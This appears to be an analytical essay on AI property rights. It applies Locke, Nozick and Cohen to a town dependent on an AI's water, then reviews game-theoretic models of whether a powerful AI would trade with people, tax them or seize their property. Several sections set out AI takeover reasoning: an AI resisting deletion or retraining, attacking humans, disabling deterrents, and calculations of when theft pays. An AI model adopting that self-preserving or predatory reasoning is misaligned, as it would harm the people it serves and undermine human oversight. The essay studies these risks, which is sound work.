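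A person has Locke's right only if they are in serious need, have no other way to live, and face someone with more than enough. The residents had no such claim while their own works still ran, but they have one now that the works can no longer keep them all alive. However, Locke's right covers only survival, so the AI could cut the supply from 100 units to 10 without violating it.

Locke based this right on a God who is the father of everyone, so an unbeliever or an AI has no obvious reason to accept it. A secular argument might be that people have no reason to respect a system of property that lets one owner starve all the others. Locke also held that people have a duty to preserve others only when their own survival isn't at stake. An AI that needed all its energy to keep running would have no surplus to give, but the town's AI is nowhere near that position.

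Nozick rejected arguments from need. A right to life, he wrote, is not a right to whatever one needs to live, because those things may belong to other people. But he had a different reason for thinking that nobody could own all the water in a desert and charge what he liked for it.

### The only water hole

Nozick kept a version of Locke's "enough, and as good", now known as the Lockean proviso. Under his version, taking an unowned thing doesn't create a permanent right to it if other people become worse off because they can no longer use it. Nozick meant this narrowly, so an owner doesn't breach the proviso merely by leaving others less to acquire or by competing with them for customers. Someone whose taking would otherwise breach it may still take the thing if he compensates the people affected.

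Under Nozick's proviso, a man who takes the only water hole in a desert can't charge whatever he likes for the water. The same applies if he rightfully owned one of several water holes and the others dried up through no fault of his. Nor can the owner of the only island in an area order a shipwrecked sailor off it. Nozick argued that these owners never had a right to do such things, because every title carries what he called the "historical shadow" of the proviso. He therefore didn't treat these cases as emergencies in which need overrides a property right.

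Even if the AI had bought the town's wells one by one from willing sellers at fair prices, its combined holdings could still breach the proviso. Nozick expected this almost never to happen, because each purchase would raise the price of the remaining wells. He imagined an exception in which a buyer made secret bids to all the owners at once, and each sold believing he could easily buy more from the others. A superintelligence skilled at planning and persuasion might well manage this.

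Nozick's proviso mainly protects the residents' access to the land and water, and it protects them much less when the AI has made something new. Nozick's example is a medical researcher who synthesises a drug from common chemicals and will sell it only on his own terms. Patients may die without it, but he hasn't made them worse off, because they can still get the chemicals. Much of what the residents receive may be like the drug, including medicines no human had invented and power from machines no human could design.

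Discoveries fall in between. A person who finds a useful substance in a remote place deprives nobody at first, but other people would probably have found it eventually, so Nozick thought the finder's right might have to be limited. He defended time limits on patents in the same way. By this reasoning, if human chemists would have discovered one of the AI's medicines within 15 years, its exclusive right should last about 15 years, and if they never would have, the right could last indefinitely. Nobody could estimate with much confidence how long humans would have taken, and the best judge would probably be the AI itself.

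Nozick noted that the desert case would be different if the owner's water hole had survived because he took special precautions. The town's AI could make a similar argument, since it maintained its pumps while the residents let theirs rust. But Nozick's owner had no part in drying up the other holes, whereas the residents stopped maintaining their pumps because the AI supplied water for free. Nozick recognised a comparable effect with inventions. Once people know that something exists, they stop trying to invent it, so their failure to invent it later is poor evidence that they couldn't have. Similarly, the rusted pumps are poor evidence that the residents couldn't have maintained their own supply.

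### Worse off than what?

To apply the proviso, we need a baseline against which to compare the residents' present position. If the baseline is their old life on 20 units, they are far better off with 100, and the AI satisfies the proviso. If the baseline is the 5 units they could now produce by themselves, even a supply of 6 would satisfy it, although anyone who had to live on 6 would die.

The more dependent the residents become, the less the AI must do to satisfy the proviso. But their dependence can also give them a claim to the AI's surplus, since Locke's right to another's surplus arises only when people have no other means of living.

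*You Own Yourself and Nothing Else* states the proviso more exactly, as the requirement that no one be worse off, if everyone respected the owner's claims, than in the closest possible world without the appropriation. This version makes it easier to see how the baseline can shift. Suppose the AI claims the reservoir in its first week. In the closest world where it makes no claim, the residents go on living from their own works, so the baseline is 20. If it waits ten years, the closest world may be one in which the works have decayed and the baseline is 5. By waiting, an AI could then acquire a right it couldn't have acquired at the start. The natural remedy is to fix the baseline at the date when the supply began, and Nozick's treatment of inventions supports this.

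The same work concludes that nobody has ever appropriated any natural resources. The requirement that everyone respect the owner's claims suggests why an AI would have difficulty too. An AI that owned the reservoir would be entitled to keep people away from it. Unless supplying the 100 units is a condition of ownership, the residents could respect the AI's claim perfectly and receive nothing. But this argument also counts against the residents, since any of them who owned a spring could keep her neighbours away from it.

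Other critics thought Nozick had chosen the wrong baseline. In *Nozick on Appropriation*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (1985) described libertarianism as starting from the claim that each person owns himself and his powers, and ending with the claim that people may own unlimited and very unequal amounts of the world. Cohen objected that Nozick compared private ownership only with leaving the land in common use. Someone else might have taken the land and managed it just as well, or everyone might have owned it jointly and decided together what to do with it. A worker can be better off than he would have been on common land but much worse off than under either of these arrangements. Nozick also assumed that the land originally belonged to nobody, when it might have belonged to everyone.

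Suppose the residents had jointly owned the whole valley when the AI arrived, and had let it in in exchange for half of what it produced. Each resident would now have 5,000 units, fifty times what they actually get.

The best libertarian reply is that Cohen's comparison is too strict a test. If an owner had to leave everyone at least as well off as under every other arrangement, nobody could own anything. Joint ownership would fail the same test, because some people would do better by taking land for themselves. And if joint ownership requires everyone to agree before anyone uses anything, people would starve in the middle of plenty, as Locke remarked.

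A libertarian could add that the 5,000 units come mostly from the AI's work, while the valley alone gave the residents only 20. Locke guessed that labour accounts for 90%, or perhaps 99%, of the value of useful goods. If nature contributed 1% of the AI's output and the residents owned all of nature's share, they would be due the 100 units each that they now receive. If nature contributed 10%, they would be due 1,000 each. But it's doubtful that production can be divided this way, since an AI with no land or water would produce nothing.

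| Standard | Units per person | Share of the AI's output |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick, compared with what residents could produce now | 5 | 0.05% |
| Locke's right to survive | 10 | 0.1% |
| Nozick, compared with life before the AI | 20 | 0.2% |
| Nature's share, if labour accounts for 99 percent | 100 | 1% |
| Nature's share, if labour accounts for 90 percent | 1,000 | 10% |
| Joint owners who bargained for half | 5,000 | 50% |

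The libertarian reply shows that the baseline can't be the best alternative for each person, but this doesn't justify choosing one of the worst. Nozick expected the choice to matter only in rare cases, such as in deserts and on islands. He called his baseline very low compared with what a society with private property produces, so that only a catastrophe would push anyone below it. That was a reasonable expectation for economies in which owners need workers and have to pay them enough to turn up. An owner that needs no workers could keep people just above the baseline indefinitely, however much it produced. The residents' moral claim might then be worth 20 units or 5,000, depending on which baseline is chosen.

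### The law in 2026

No major legal system now lets an AI own anything. Chesterman (2026) writes in *From Slaves to Synths?* that AI systems remain "tools and property" for now. In the United States, Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed statutes that deny legal personhood to AI, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would bar AI systems from owning property.

States could change this. Lawyers distinguish natural persons, who are human beings, from juridical persons, which are other entities that the law allows to hold rights and duties. Most juridical persons are companies and other organisations of people, but they also include temples in India and a river in New Zealand. Chesterman concludes that most legal systems could make AI a juridical person, but that none has to and none should for now.

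Chesterman considers two kinds of reason for granting AI legal personhood. The first is convenience. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. Chesterman answers that a carmaker could then tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. AI also does not need personhood to trade, since American law already recognises contracts that software makes on someone's behalf. The second reason is that some beings deserve recognition for their own sake. Chesterman sees no evidence of consciousness in today's systems, but he leaves open what the law should do if a machine ever demonstrated it.

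The point about the car is less convincing for an AI that already controls great wealth. If the town's AI owned the pumps, it could easily afford to compensate a family whose water it had cut off, but the family would still need a court that could make the AI pay.

People can already let an AI manage resources without giving it ownership. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* suggests that current law can probably offer little more than a contract to keep an AI running and limited authority for it to spend money on purposes a person has already set. The paper gives the example of the American businesswoman Leona Helmsley, who tried to leave 12 million dollars to her dog, an amount a judge reduced to 2 million. Unlike a dog, an AI could manage the money itself, and the paper asks what would happen if a thousand AIs with inheritances decided to buy an island.

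### Should an AI own itself?

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) argues that an AI should own the computing resources it needs to exist and its weights, the numbers set by training that determine its behavior. These rights would be inalienable, like a human's right to bodily integrity. Her main reason, discussed in the next section, is that an AI whose existence was secure would have less to gain from seizing power. She also compares AI companies' claims to own their systems with slave-owners' claims to own people. If some AIs are persons, their makers' legal title to them does not determine what they are owed.

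The comparison with a human body is significantly weaker because each person has only one body, while an AI can copy its weights thousands of times, and each copy would need its own computers. Sekatskaya leaves open how to count agents that can be copied. If every copy had an inalienable right to the computers it ran on, an AI could acquire more protected property just by copying itself.

Computers also need land, electricity and often water to cool them. In a drought, the AI's right to keep running could conflict with the residents' need to drink. Locke's right wouldn't help them much, because it applies only to surplus, and the AI could say it needed these resources to survive. To work, the proposal would have to set a fixed limit on how much computing power counts as necessary and specify who gets resources first in a shortage.

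The proposal could also grant far more than it appears to. On Cohen's account of libertarianism, those who own themselves also own their powers, and by using those powers they can come to own very unequal amounts of the world. Among humans this inequality has some limit, because no one can do everybody's work. But an AI that owned itself and did nearly all the work could claim nearly everything produced, subject only to the proviso. This is a good reason to separate a right not to be deleted from a right to whatever one makes, though it isn't an argument for denying that any AI could be a person.

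Under Roman law, a slave could not own anything, but he could control property. His master could set aside a fund for him to trade with, called the *peculium*. The slave might run a business for years, but the master kept the title and could take everything back. Some modern scholars have proposed the *peculium* as a model for AI, though Chesterman doubts the wisdom of relying on the law of slavery.

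In the town, neither the residents nor a company that owned the AI could take anything back, even if they kept legal title, so the AI would lose very little by owning nothing. Title would matter more to AIs that traded with one another and with people, because a buyer wants to know that courts will uphold the seller's rights. Chesterman notes that licensing, liability and penalties all depend on a state that can compel obedience. He suspects that people may eventually have to ask whether AIs will recognise them, instead of whether to recognise AIs.

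## Would a powerful AI trade with people or take from them?

An AI that no court could compel would respect people's property only if it had its own reason to, and that reason might be self-interest. People who are alive and free to work may produce things the AI wants, and it might get more by buying from them or taxing them than by seizing everything at once. Economists have long used this reasoning to explain why some bandits and kings leave their victims enough to live on. The models in this section apply it to an AI that may not care about people, and they all assume that people still produce something the AI wants.

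### Why both sides would attack

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from present law, under which an AI is its developer's property. Suppose an AI's goals overlap with its developer's by 40 percent. The developer would rather run a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 percent, and the law lets it delete or retrain the old AI. Either would stop the AI from achieving its goals, so the AI has a reason to resist. If it resisted, the police and perhaps the army would help the developer. The AI therefore has to treat people in general as opponents, not just the developer.

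Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game between humans and AIs. Each player can either attack, by trying to permanently disempower the other, or ignore the other and pursue its own projects. Shutting down or retraining the AI counts as a human attack.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

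If humans attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Humans face the same payoffs, so attacking is better for each side whatever the other does. Both attack and get 1,000 each, though they would get 3,000 each if they ignored each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. That order depends on the assumptions that attacking is better than being attacked and that war destroys much of what the two sides are fighting over.

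Threats of punishment can't solve the problem, because they can't make the outcome any worse for an AI that already expects to be deleted. A guarantee of survival, such as Sekatskaya's proposal to let an AI own its weights and computers, might work better. Salib and Goldstein test a similar but weaker guarantee, a right not to be deleted or retrained, under which humans may still make the AI work for them. In their example, this right gives the AI 1,500 and reduces humans' gain from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI then obeys, because it would get only 1,000 from a war. Humans still get more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone.

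This peace depends heavily on the numbers. The AI must get more than 1,000 and humans must keep more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. If a one-sided victory were worth 3,999, no version of the right would work. The AI also has reason to doubt that the right will last, since humans would gain by revoking it. Owning its computers would give the AI more than a right not to be deleted, but humans would gain by revoking that ownership too.

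### Many small trades

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue. Humans and AIs couldn't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. But a court can enforce a small bargain, such as some computing time in exchange for a vaccine. Without a court, each side would do better by taking what the other delivered and giving nothing back. If the cheated side can sue, each side does better by trading honestly, and both gain from the trade.

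Property rights let the AI keep what it earns, and the right to sue over damage stops people from getting good terms by threatening to destroy it. Salib and Goldstein give a historical example of trade without such security. The Portuguese Inquisition confiscated the assets of merchants it arrested, and foreigners who had lent them money couldn't get it back, so foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with anyone in Portugal.

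A gain of 3 is tiny compared with 5,000, but the two sides can trade again and again, while an attack ends all trade. After 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, slightly more than it would have got from a successful attack. This count ignores discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein suggest that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. That is too optimistic. If each side values the next trade at $\delta$ times the present one, an endless series of trades is worth

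$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta},$$

which reaches 5,000 only if $\delta$ is at least 0.9994. If $\delta$ is 0.999, trading forever is worth 3,000, and no number of trades is enough. How demanding this is depends on how often the two sides trade. With one trade a day, they need to value next year at about 80 percent of this year, which is quite plausible. With one trade a year, they need to value it at 99.94 percent.

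The series must also have no known end, since each side would otherwise plan to attack before the last trade. Even then, peace isn't guaranteed, because if one side expects the other to attack, it does better by attacking too. Let $V$ be the value to the AI of trading indefinitely, and $p$ the probability, in its estimate, that humans will trade and not attack. Trading is the better choice if

$$pV > 5000p + 1000(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p > \frac{1000}{V-4000}.$$

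The AI must be 99.9 percent sure that people intend to keep trading if trade is worth 5,001, but a probability of 17 percent is enough if trade is worth 10,000. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting the rights early, while AIs are still weak enough for people to exploit freely. Giving up the profit from exploiting them would be a believable sign that people meant to keep trading.

Studies of human groups suggest that trade promotes peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But these groups had much the same abilities and needs, so the findings provide little evidence about an AI that could do people's work itself.

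### An AI that expects to win

In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an interview for the podcast AXRP, Filan suggested that there is no prisoner's dilemma if one side knows it would win a fight, and Salib agreed. An AI with nothing to fear from people does better by fighting them than by leaving them alone, so the peace that AI rights are supposed to secure is no longer better for both sides. Salib added that the AI's decision also depends on how valuable people are to it as trading partners.

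Salib and Goldstein accordingly limit their proposal to AIs of "moderate power", which stand some chance of defeating humanity but would run a real risk in trying. If the first AIs that people consider for rights are much stronger, they write, "We are dead either way." They think an AI could be far more capable than people and still count as moderate, provided it would lose something in a war or gain something from trade.

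To show how the cost of war leaves room for a settlement, they imagine that a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can then expect 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. If instead the AI had a 99 percent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 percent, the AI could expect about 98 percent from fighting and humans about 1 percent. Peace would still be better for both, but only if humans got between about 1 and 2 percent. If the AI were certain to win and the war destroyed nothing, no peaceful division would leave both sides better off than fighting.

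People could try to make sure that an AI would lose a lot by going to war with them. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked, which might hurt the AI much more than it hurt people. This is a reasonable idea against a moderately powerful AI, but a superintelligence might find the system and disable it before attacking.

Filan also asked why AIs would need contract law when reputation keeps most everyday dealings honest. Salib replied that reputation works best in small communities where the same people deal with each other repeatedly, and that trade among strangers needs courts. He added that, at present, a company could empty its AI's digital wallet and the law would treat the money as the company's own. This is a good argument for giving weak AIs legal protection against people, but in the town the residents need protection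 from the AI.

### When nobody can punish the AI

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) assumes there are no courts, then removes people's other defences one at a time. His AI gives human welfare no weight. Its goal is to make paperclips, but it needs zinc to make them, and people own the zinc.

At the start, a human government can still punish the AI. The AI would rather steal the zinc than buy it, but would rather buy it than be punished for stealing. People will punish a theft only if they lose less by punishing it than by letting it go. If they would lose 50 by letting it go and 30 by punishing it, they will punish it, and the AI, expecting this, buys the zinc. If they would lose 70 by punishing it, the AI steals. Thompson compares this to how societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much. An AI could exploit this by stealing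 from many people in amounts too small to be worth pursuing.

Thompson next supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. If it takes everything, people move some of their production to a rival's territory and never bring it back. The AI can avoid this by "skimming", or taking a smaller amount each year so that people stay. He calls the result a "market for theft", in which AIs compete by robbing people less.

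People can threaten to leave for a rival AI if that rival wants what they produce. But they will put up with their current AI taking some of what they produce as long as moving would be worse, so it can take more from those who find it harder to move. The threat is also weaker when people can't take the source of the value with them. If most of a mine's value is in the ore rather than the miners' skill, the AI loses little when the miners leave.

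### To tax or to steal

People may have nowhere to go, for example if the rival AIs agree not to compete or one becomes much stronger than the rest. Thompson applies an idea from the economist Mancur Olson to this case. A ruler with a secure monopoly on theft has an "encompassing interest" in his subjects' output, because he can take more when they produce more. He therefore taxes them but leaves them enough that they still have a reason to work.

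Suppose the town's residents run a zinc mine. The AI can seize everything now and get $S$ tonnes. The residents will then see little point in mining, and it will get only $s$ tonnes in each later year. Alternatively, it can tax them $T$ tonnes every year. Let $\delta$, between 0 and 1, be the weight the AI puts on next year compared with this year. Taxing forever is worth

$$T + \delta T + \delta^2 T + \dots = \frac{T}{1-\delta},$$

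and stealing is worth

$$S + \delta s + \delta^2 s + \dots = S + \frac{\delta s}{1-\delta}.$$

The AI does at least as well by taxing when the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by $1-\delta$ gives $T \ge S - \delta S + \delta s$, which rearranges to

$$\delta(S-s) \ge S-T.$$

The right-hand side is the extra zinc the AI gets this year by stealing. The left-hand side is the fall in its takings after the theft, weighted by how much it cares about next year. Dividing by $S-s$ gives the smallest weight on next year at which the AI would still choose to tax.

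| Case | S | T | s | Lowest $\delta$ at which the AI taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents mine a lot | 100 | 40 | 10 | 0.67 |
| Residents mine little | 100 | 12 | 10 | 0.98 |
| The AI can run the mine better itself | 100 | 12 | 50 | None (1.76, but $\delta$ can't exceed 1) |

Even a fairly impatient AI taxes the residents rather than steals from them if they can hand over 40 tonnes a year. If they can hand over only 12, the AI taxes them only if it values next year almost as much as this one. But if it could evict them and mine 50 tonnes a year with its own machines, no degree of patience protects them, because stealing yields more in the first year and in every later year. A more patient AI then has even more to gain from stealing.

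The disputed case, in which the AI can run the mine better itself, departs from Thompson's assumptions. He assumes that $T$ is greater than $s$, because people who have lost everything have less reason, or less ability, to produce. This makes sense for a king who seizes a harvest, since he still needs peasants to grow the next one, but much less sense for an AI that can do the work itself.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because a digital system with backups has no natural lifespan. But a long life isn't enough to make $\delta$ high. An AI can invest what it steals, so it should also prefer zinc now if zinc now can earn a return. If its investments grow at a rate $r$ per year, then $\delta$ is $1/(1+r)$, and the condition for taxing becomes

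$$T-s \ge r(S-T).$$

In the first case in the table, the AI taxes only if its investments grow by at most 50 percent a year. In the second, the limit is about 2.3 percent, which many ordinary investments exceed today. An AI that could double its machinery every year would steal in both cases, no matter how long it expected to exist, unless the residents' output was also growing quickly.

Thompson also warns against a proposal by some safety researchers to build AIs that care only about the near future, so that they have less reason to seek power. In his model this could backfire, because an AI that doesn't care about next year steals everything now. The warning is sound if the AI wants people's work, but if it wants their land for its own machines, making it more patient doesn't help them.

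Taxation may also leave people very badly off. Thompson accepts that his reasoning applies to slavery too, and expects a patient slave-owning AI to provide food, healthcare and education to the extent that they increase output. That would not protect residents who are too old or ill to work. He also suggests that the AI might commit to a fixed tax rate so that people would produce more, though it isn't obvious who could enforce this.

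### Payment in advance

In the last of Thompson's models, the AI gets only one chance to take anything, perhaps because other AIs will soon take over the area. It has no future takings to protect, so it will steal whatever it finds. But it can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, so the residents can choose to mine only enough for themselves until the AI pays them for more. Thompson based this model on the economist Peter Leeson's account of trade with bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule.

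The AI then has to choose between paying now for zinc it will receive later and ignoring the residents. Let $E$ be the value to it of the trade, $I$ the value of using its time elsewhere, and $\beta$ the weight it puts on the later period. It pays in advance if

$$\beta E \ge I, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \beta \ge \frac{I}{E}.$$

If trading with the residents is worth 30 to the AI and ignoring them is worth 20, the AI does better by trading as long as $\beta$ is at least 0.67. The residents keep their side of the bargain because the AI would otherwise seize what little they have.

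Refusing to produce works only if people can live without the AI in the meantime. The town's residents could have held out in the first week, but not after ten years, when their old works can no longer keep them all alive. If they refused to mine, the AI could stop supplying them and wait. They would also have to refuse together, even though the AI could offer food to anyone who went back to work.

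Thompson concludes that people suffer the worst outcome only if they can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. The mining case shows that it can also happen when the AI doesn't need their work. Thompson does consider a self-sufficient AI that harms people as a side effect of its projects, and suggests that they might pay it to stop. But it's hard to see what they could offer an AI that needs nothing from them.

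### Comparative advantage

Both works argue that an AI could be better than people at everything and still gain by employing them. The argument relies on comparative advantage, an idea economists use to explain why rich countries trade with poor ones. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who bills 1,000 dollars an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges 300 dollars. Alice hires Betty because doing the return herself would cost her 500 dollars in lost fees.

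An AI might be in Alice's position. Salib and Goldstein imagine one that wants only to discover prime numbers. Repairing its own servers would take time away from that, so it might pay people to do the repairs. Thompson similarly suggests that an AI's processing power might be more useful for interstellar engineering than for producing zinc. The economist Noah Smith has argued on the same grounds that people could keep well-paid jobs in a world of superhuman AI.

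Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that this argument fails when AIs can be copied cheaply. Alice hires Betty because there is only one Alice. If she could run a copy of herself for 50 dollars an hour, the copy would do the return for 25 dollars, so she would have no reason to pay Betty 300. A much simpler program might also be enough to mine zinc, so an AI wouldn't need to copy its whole mind. Human miners would then be competing with that program rather than with an AI whose time is better spent on interstellar engineering.

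The cost of a copy therefore limits how much people can earn. Suppose a resident of the town could look after the AI's servers for a year, and a copy with a robot body could do the same work for 40 units. The AI would pay a person up to 40 units, twice what the residents lived on before it came. If the copy cost 4 units, the AI would pay at most 4, and nobody can live on less than 10. Betty's comparative advantage might get her an offer of work, but at a wage that wouldn't keep her alive.

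Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI could copy itself and wouldn't be short of time the way Alice is. They reply that copies need chips and electricity. If chips are scarce, using some to run a copy that repairs servers leaves fewer for finding primes. If the chips needed for a year of repairs could otherwise produce 1,000 units of what the AI wants, it would gain by paying a person anything less than that to do the repairs. People don't need advanced chips to live, so it could pay them in food and medicine, which it can supply while giving up comparatively little.

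The reply depends on which resource is scarce. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that it fails if the AI is short of energy, because people need energy too and would use more of it than the AI for the same work. The AI would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark." They hope a very capable AI would escape this shortage by building fusion reactors, making chips the scarce resource again.

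That could happen, and it might last for years if chip factories were slow to build. But an AI with plentiful energy could use it to make more chips. It would have reason to keep making them until an extra chip was worth no more than the energy, land and materials that went into it. People need energy and land too, so growing their food would again compete with building and running the AI's machines. The reply to Kulveit is therefore strongest during a transition, while the AI can't expand its hardware quickly, and much weaker over the long run.

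Salib and Goldstein also say people might keep some advantages over AIs for longer than expected, though they don't expect these to last forever. Human hands may remain better at some delicate work, and AIs trained on human writing might come to prefer that people do certain jobs. People could also sell the AI things they already own, such as land or ore, but they can sell each thing only once.

Even if human labour keeps some value, comparative advantage shows only that the AI gains more by trading with people than by having no dealings with them, not that it gains more by trading than by taking what they have. Suppose each resident's work is worth 12 units a year to the AI after it has paid them, while the land and energy they use would be worth 50. The AI gains from employing them, but it would gain more by removing them. People would be safe from a purely self-interested AI only if their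 work were worth more to it than the resources they use, or if it had another reason to respect their property, as Assadi argues it would.

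## Would human property be safe if people had nothing left to sell?

A rentier lives on income from assets rather than work, as many retired people do now. If AIs could do every job better and more cheaply, everyone who still had an income would be a rentier. In Thompson's models, people keep a thieving AI in check by refusing to mine zinc, but rentiers have no work to withhold.

According to an older argument, human property could be safe even if people had nothing left to sell. On this view, choosing what sort of robots to build is like choosing a country to retire in. A pensioner who moves abroad has no skills to offer. She wants low prices, some people she likes, and courts that stop anyone from taking her savings, but she doesn't need her new neighbours to share her opinions. Similarly, people with nothing to sell should worry more about whether AIs obey a law that protects property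 than about whether they have the right values. If the AIs rely on the same law to keep the peace among themselves, they will have their own reasons to maintain it. In a very rich economy, even modest savings could then buy a comfortable life.

But the pensioner picks a country where the law already covers her, and her neighbours expect to grow old too. AIs will never become human, so the argument needs some other reason why they would keep protecting people under their law.

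### Why an uncaring AI might obey the law

A single AI dealing with one person would take that person's land whenever the land was worth more to it than the trouble of taking it. When there are many AIs, law can change this. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants. Law works like a promise by a very large group to side with the victim of any attack, so even a strong thief faces a much stronger group.

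Even if AIs felt no compassion for people, an AI could not rob people safely without a coalition that held most of the power. Any AI it approached could report the plan, and the risk would grow with each one it approached. Even AIs that stood to gain would have a reason to refuse. Once a coalition had robbed one minority and got away with it, everyone would expect another robbery, and some members of the coalition would be among the next victims.

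On this account, people's weakness matters less than how power is divided among the strong. If 1,000 AIs are equally powerful, a conspiracy needs 501 of them. If three AIs together have as much power as everyone else, agreement among a few AIs may be enough, and an AI stronger than all the others combined can act alone.

This is hard to test on human societies, because compassion and conformity also restrain people. Left-handed people are a minority who could easily be outvoted, and nobody takes their houses, but most people would find taking them repugnant even if it were legal.

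### The argument from frightened owners

Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, proposes giving AIs a stake in the law by letting them earn wages, make contracts and own things. In an AXRP interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he limits the proposal to future AIs whose goals stay fairly consistent across situations. People could no longer own such AIs, but they could still own land, chip companies and even the firms that build AIs, and live on the returns. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's similar proposal, his doesn't rely on AIs wanting human labour.

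His argument has roughly these steps:

1. A complex economy needs secure property, because owners who expect to lose what they have stop working and investing.
2. Property is secure when everyone expects everyone else to respect it.
3. If AIs took everything people own, owners of every kind would become less confident of keeping what they had.
4. AIs that own property, or trade with others that do, would lose from this.
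5. Their loss would usually be greater than their share of what they took.
6. So AIs that own property have a reason to leave human property alone, even if people produce nothing.

The second step is to treat property as a focal point, a term from game theory for an option that people choose because each expects the others to choose it. Two friends separated in a railway station without phones might both go to the main clock, which is no better than any other spot except that each expects to find the other there. Existing titles work similarly because everyone knows who owns what under the present rules, and a group that wanted different rules would first have to agree on them.

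Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth about 1 trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would win any war that followed. He thinks they refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but mostly because people in the other states would wonder which state was next. Taking the property would also gain each American outside Alaska only about 3,000 dollars.

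Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that he is in much the same position as an Alaskan, so he can easily imagine being next. An AI that does valuable work may see little resemblance between itself and a person who does none. The argument's first step is also weaker when the owners are rentiers. Assadi points to the collapse of Russian industry after the Bolsheviks nationalised it, but they took factories from people who were running them, during a civil war. Taking shares from people who do no work wouldn't directly reduce output. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third step, that this would frighten other owners.

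### Would the AIs expect to be next?

Assadi replies to Filan that useful AIs will one day be obsolete too. Suppose there are three kinds of AI, of low, middling and high ability, and all of them work. The least able can see that newer models will eventually replace them, leaving them with savings and no job, just like people. So they would have good reason to oppose a rule that allows robbing those who are no longer useful.

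This requires AI progress to continue long after AIs have overtaken people. If AIs reached a physical limit, the best ones might never expect to become obsolete. Assadi suggests that demand could still change, as fashions do, so an AI perfect for this year's products might be wrong for next year's. He also argues that the top AIs would have to consider how everyone else would react. Filan imagines an economy in which the top AIs do 60 percent of the work, weaker AIs do 40 percent and people do none. If the top AIs robbed people, the weaker ones might refuse to work for the same wages, which Assadi calls a general strike.

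Filan replied that the top AIs could also destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Americans who conquered Alaska couldn't fill it with copies of themselves, so AIs would have more reason to conquer. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could wreck their own computers first, and that there will probably always be demand for some small, cheap models to do simple jobs. Both answers are plausible, but neither is certain enough for people to rely on.

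A simple calculation shows how much fear would be enough. Suppose people own a share $h$ of everything, and the AIs would divide it in proportion to what they already have. Taking it multiplies each AI's holdings by $1/(1-h)$. Let $q$ be the probability that an AI later loses everything as a result of the precedent. The AI expects to lose by taking part if

$$\frac{1-q}{1-h} < 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q > h.$$

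In an economy of many AIs, the town's residents might live on assets that entitled them to their 1 percent of output. Any AI would then do better to leave those assets alone if it thought the precedent of seizing them gave it more than a 1 percent chance of ruin. If people owned 90 percent of everything, the chance would have to be above 90 percent to deter it. The calculation leaves out losses from fighting and any fall in investment, both of which would make robbery less attractive.

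Human property is therefore safest when it is a small part of the total. Assadi expects it to become small because AIs will earn more than people and invest what they earn. The dangerous time would be earlier, if AIs could already overpower people while people still owned nearly everything. Giving AIs property sooner would shorten that period, but it would also give them more resources to fight with. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) supports letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue humans, but warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* raises a similar concern, that AIs free to accumulate wealth would be a new class of economic actor whose interests may not match human welfare.

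Assadi adds that property rights would give companies a commercial reason to make AIs trustworthy. A company couldn't keep its AI's wages, so it would profit only from an AI that wanted to hand some over. Without such rights, a company that builds a rebellious AI bears only part of the damage from a revolt. Filan pointed out that a company able to make an AI give away its wages could presumably also make it refrain from theft, so people would hardly need the property argument. Assadi agreed, provided this control could last forever. He expects the first AIs to be easy to align but thinks later generations may drift from their makers' values, and he wants property law to be in place by then.

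### One AI that needs nobody

Assadi gives three exceptions to his argument. One is a single AI that, like the town's, can do everything it needs by itself. It has no trading partners to frighten by taking people's property, so it lacks that reason to leave the property alone.

He thinks this would most likely come about through a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI software faster and faster. In a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, this depends on a number $r$, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If AIs do the research, each doubling of effort makes the researchers $2^r$ times as productive. The next doubling needs twice as much research, so it takes

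$$\frac{2}{2^r} = 2^{1-r}$$

times as long as the one before. If $r$ is 1.2, each doubling takes about 13 percent less time than the last, and progress explodes. If $r$ is 0.8, each takes about 15 percent longer, and progress fades.

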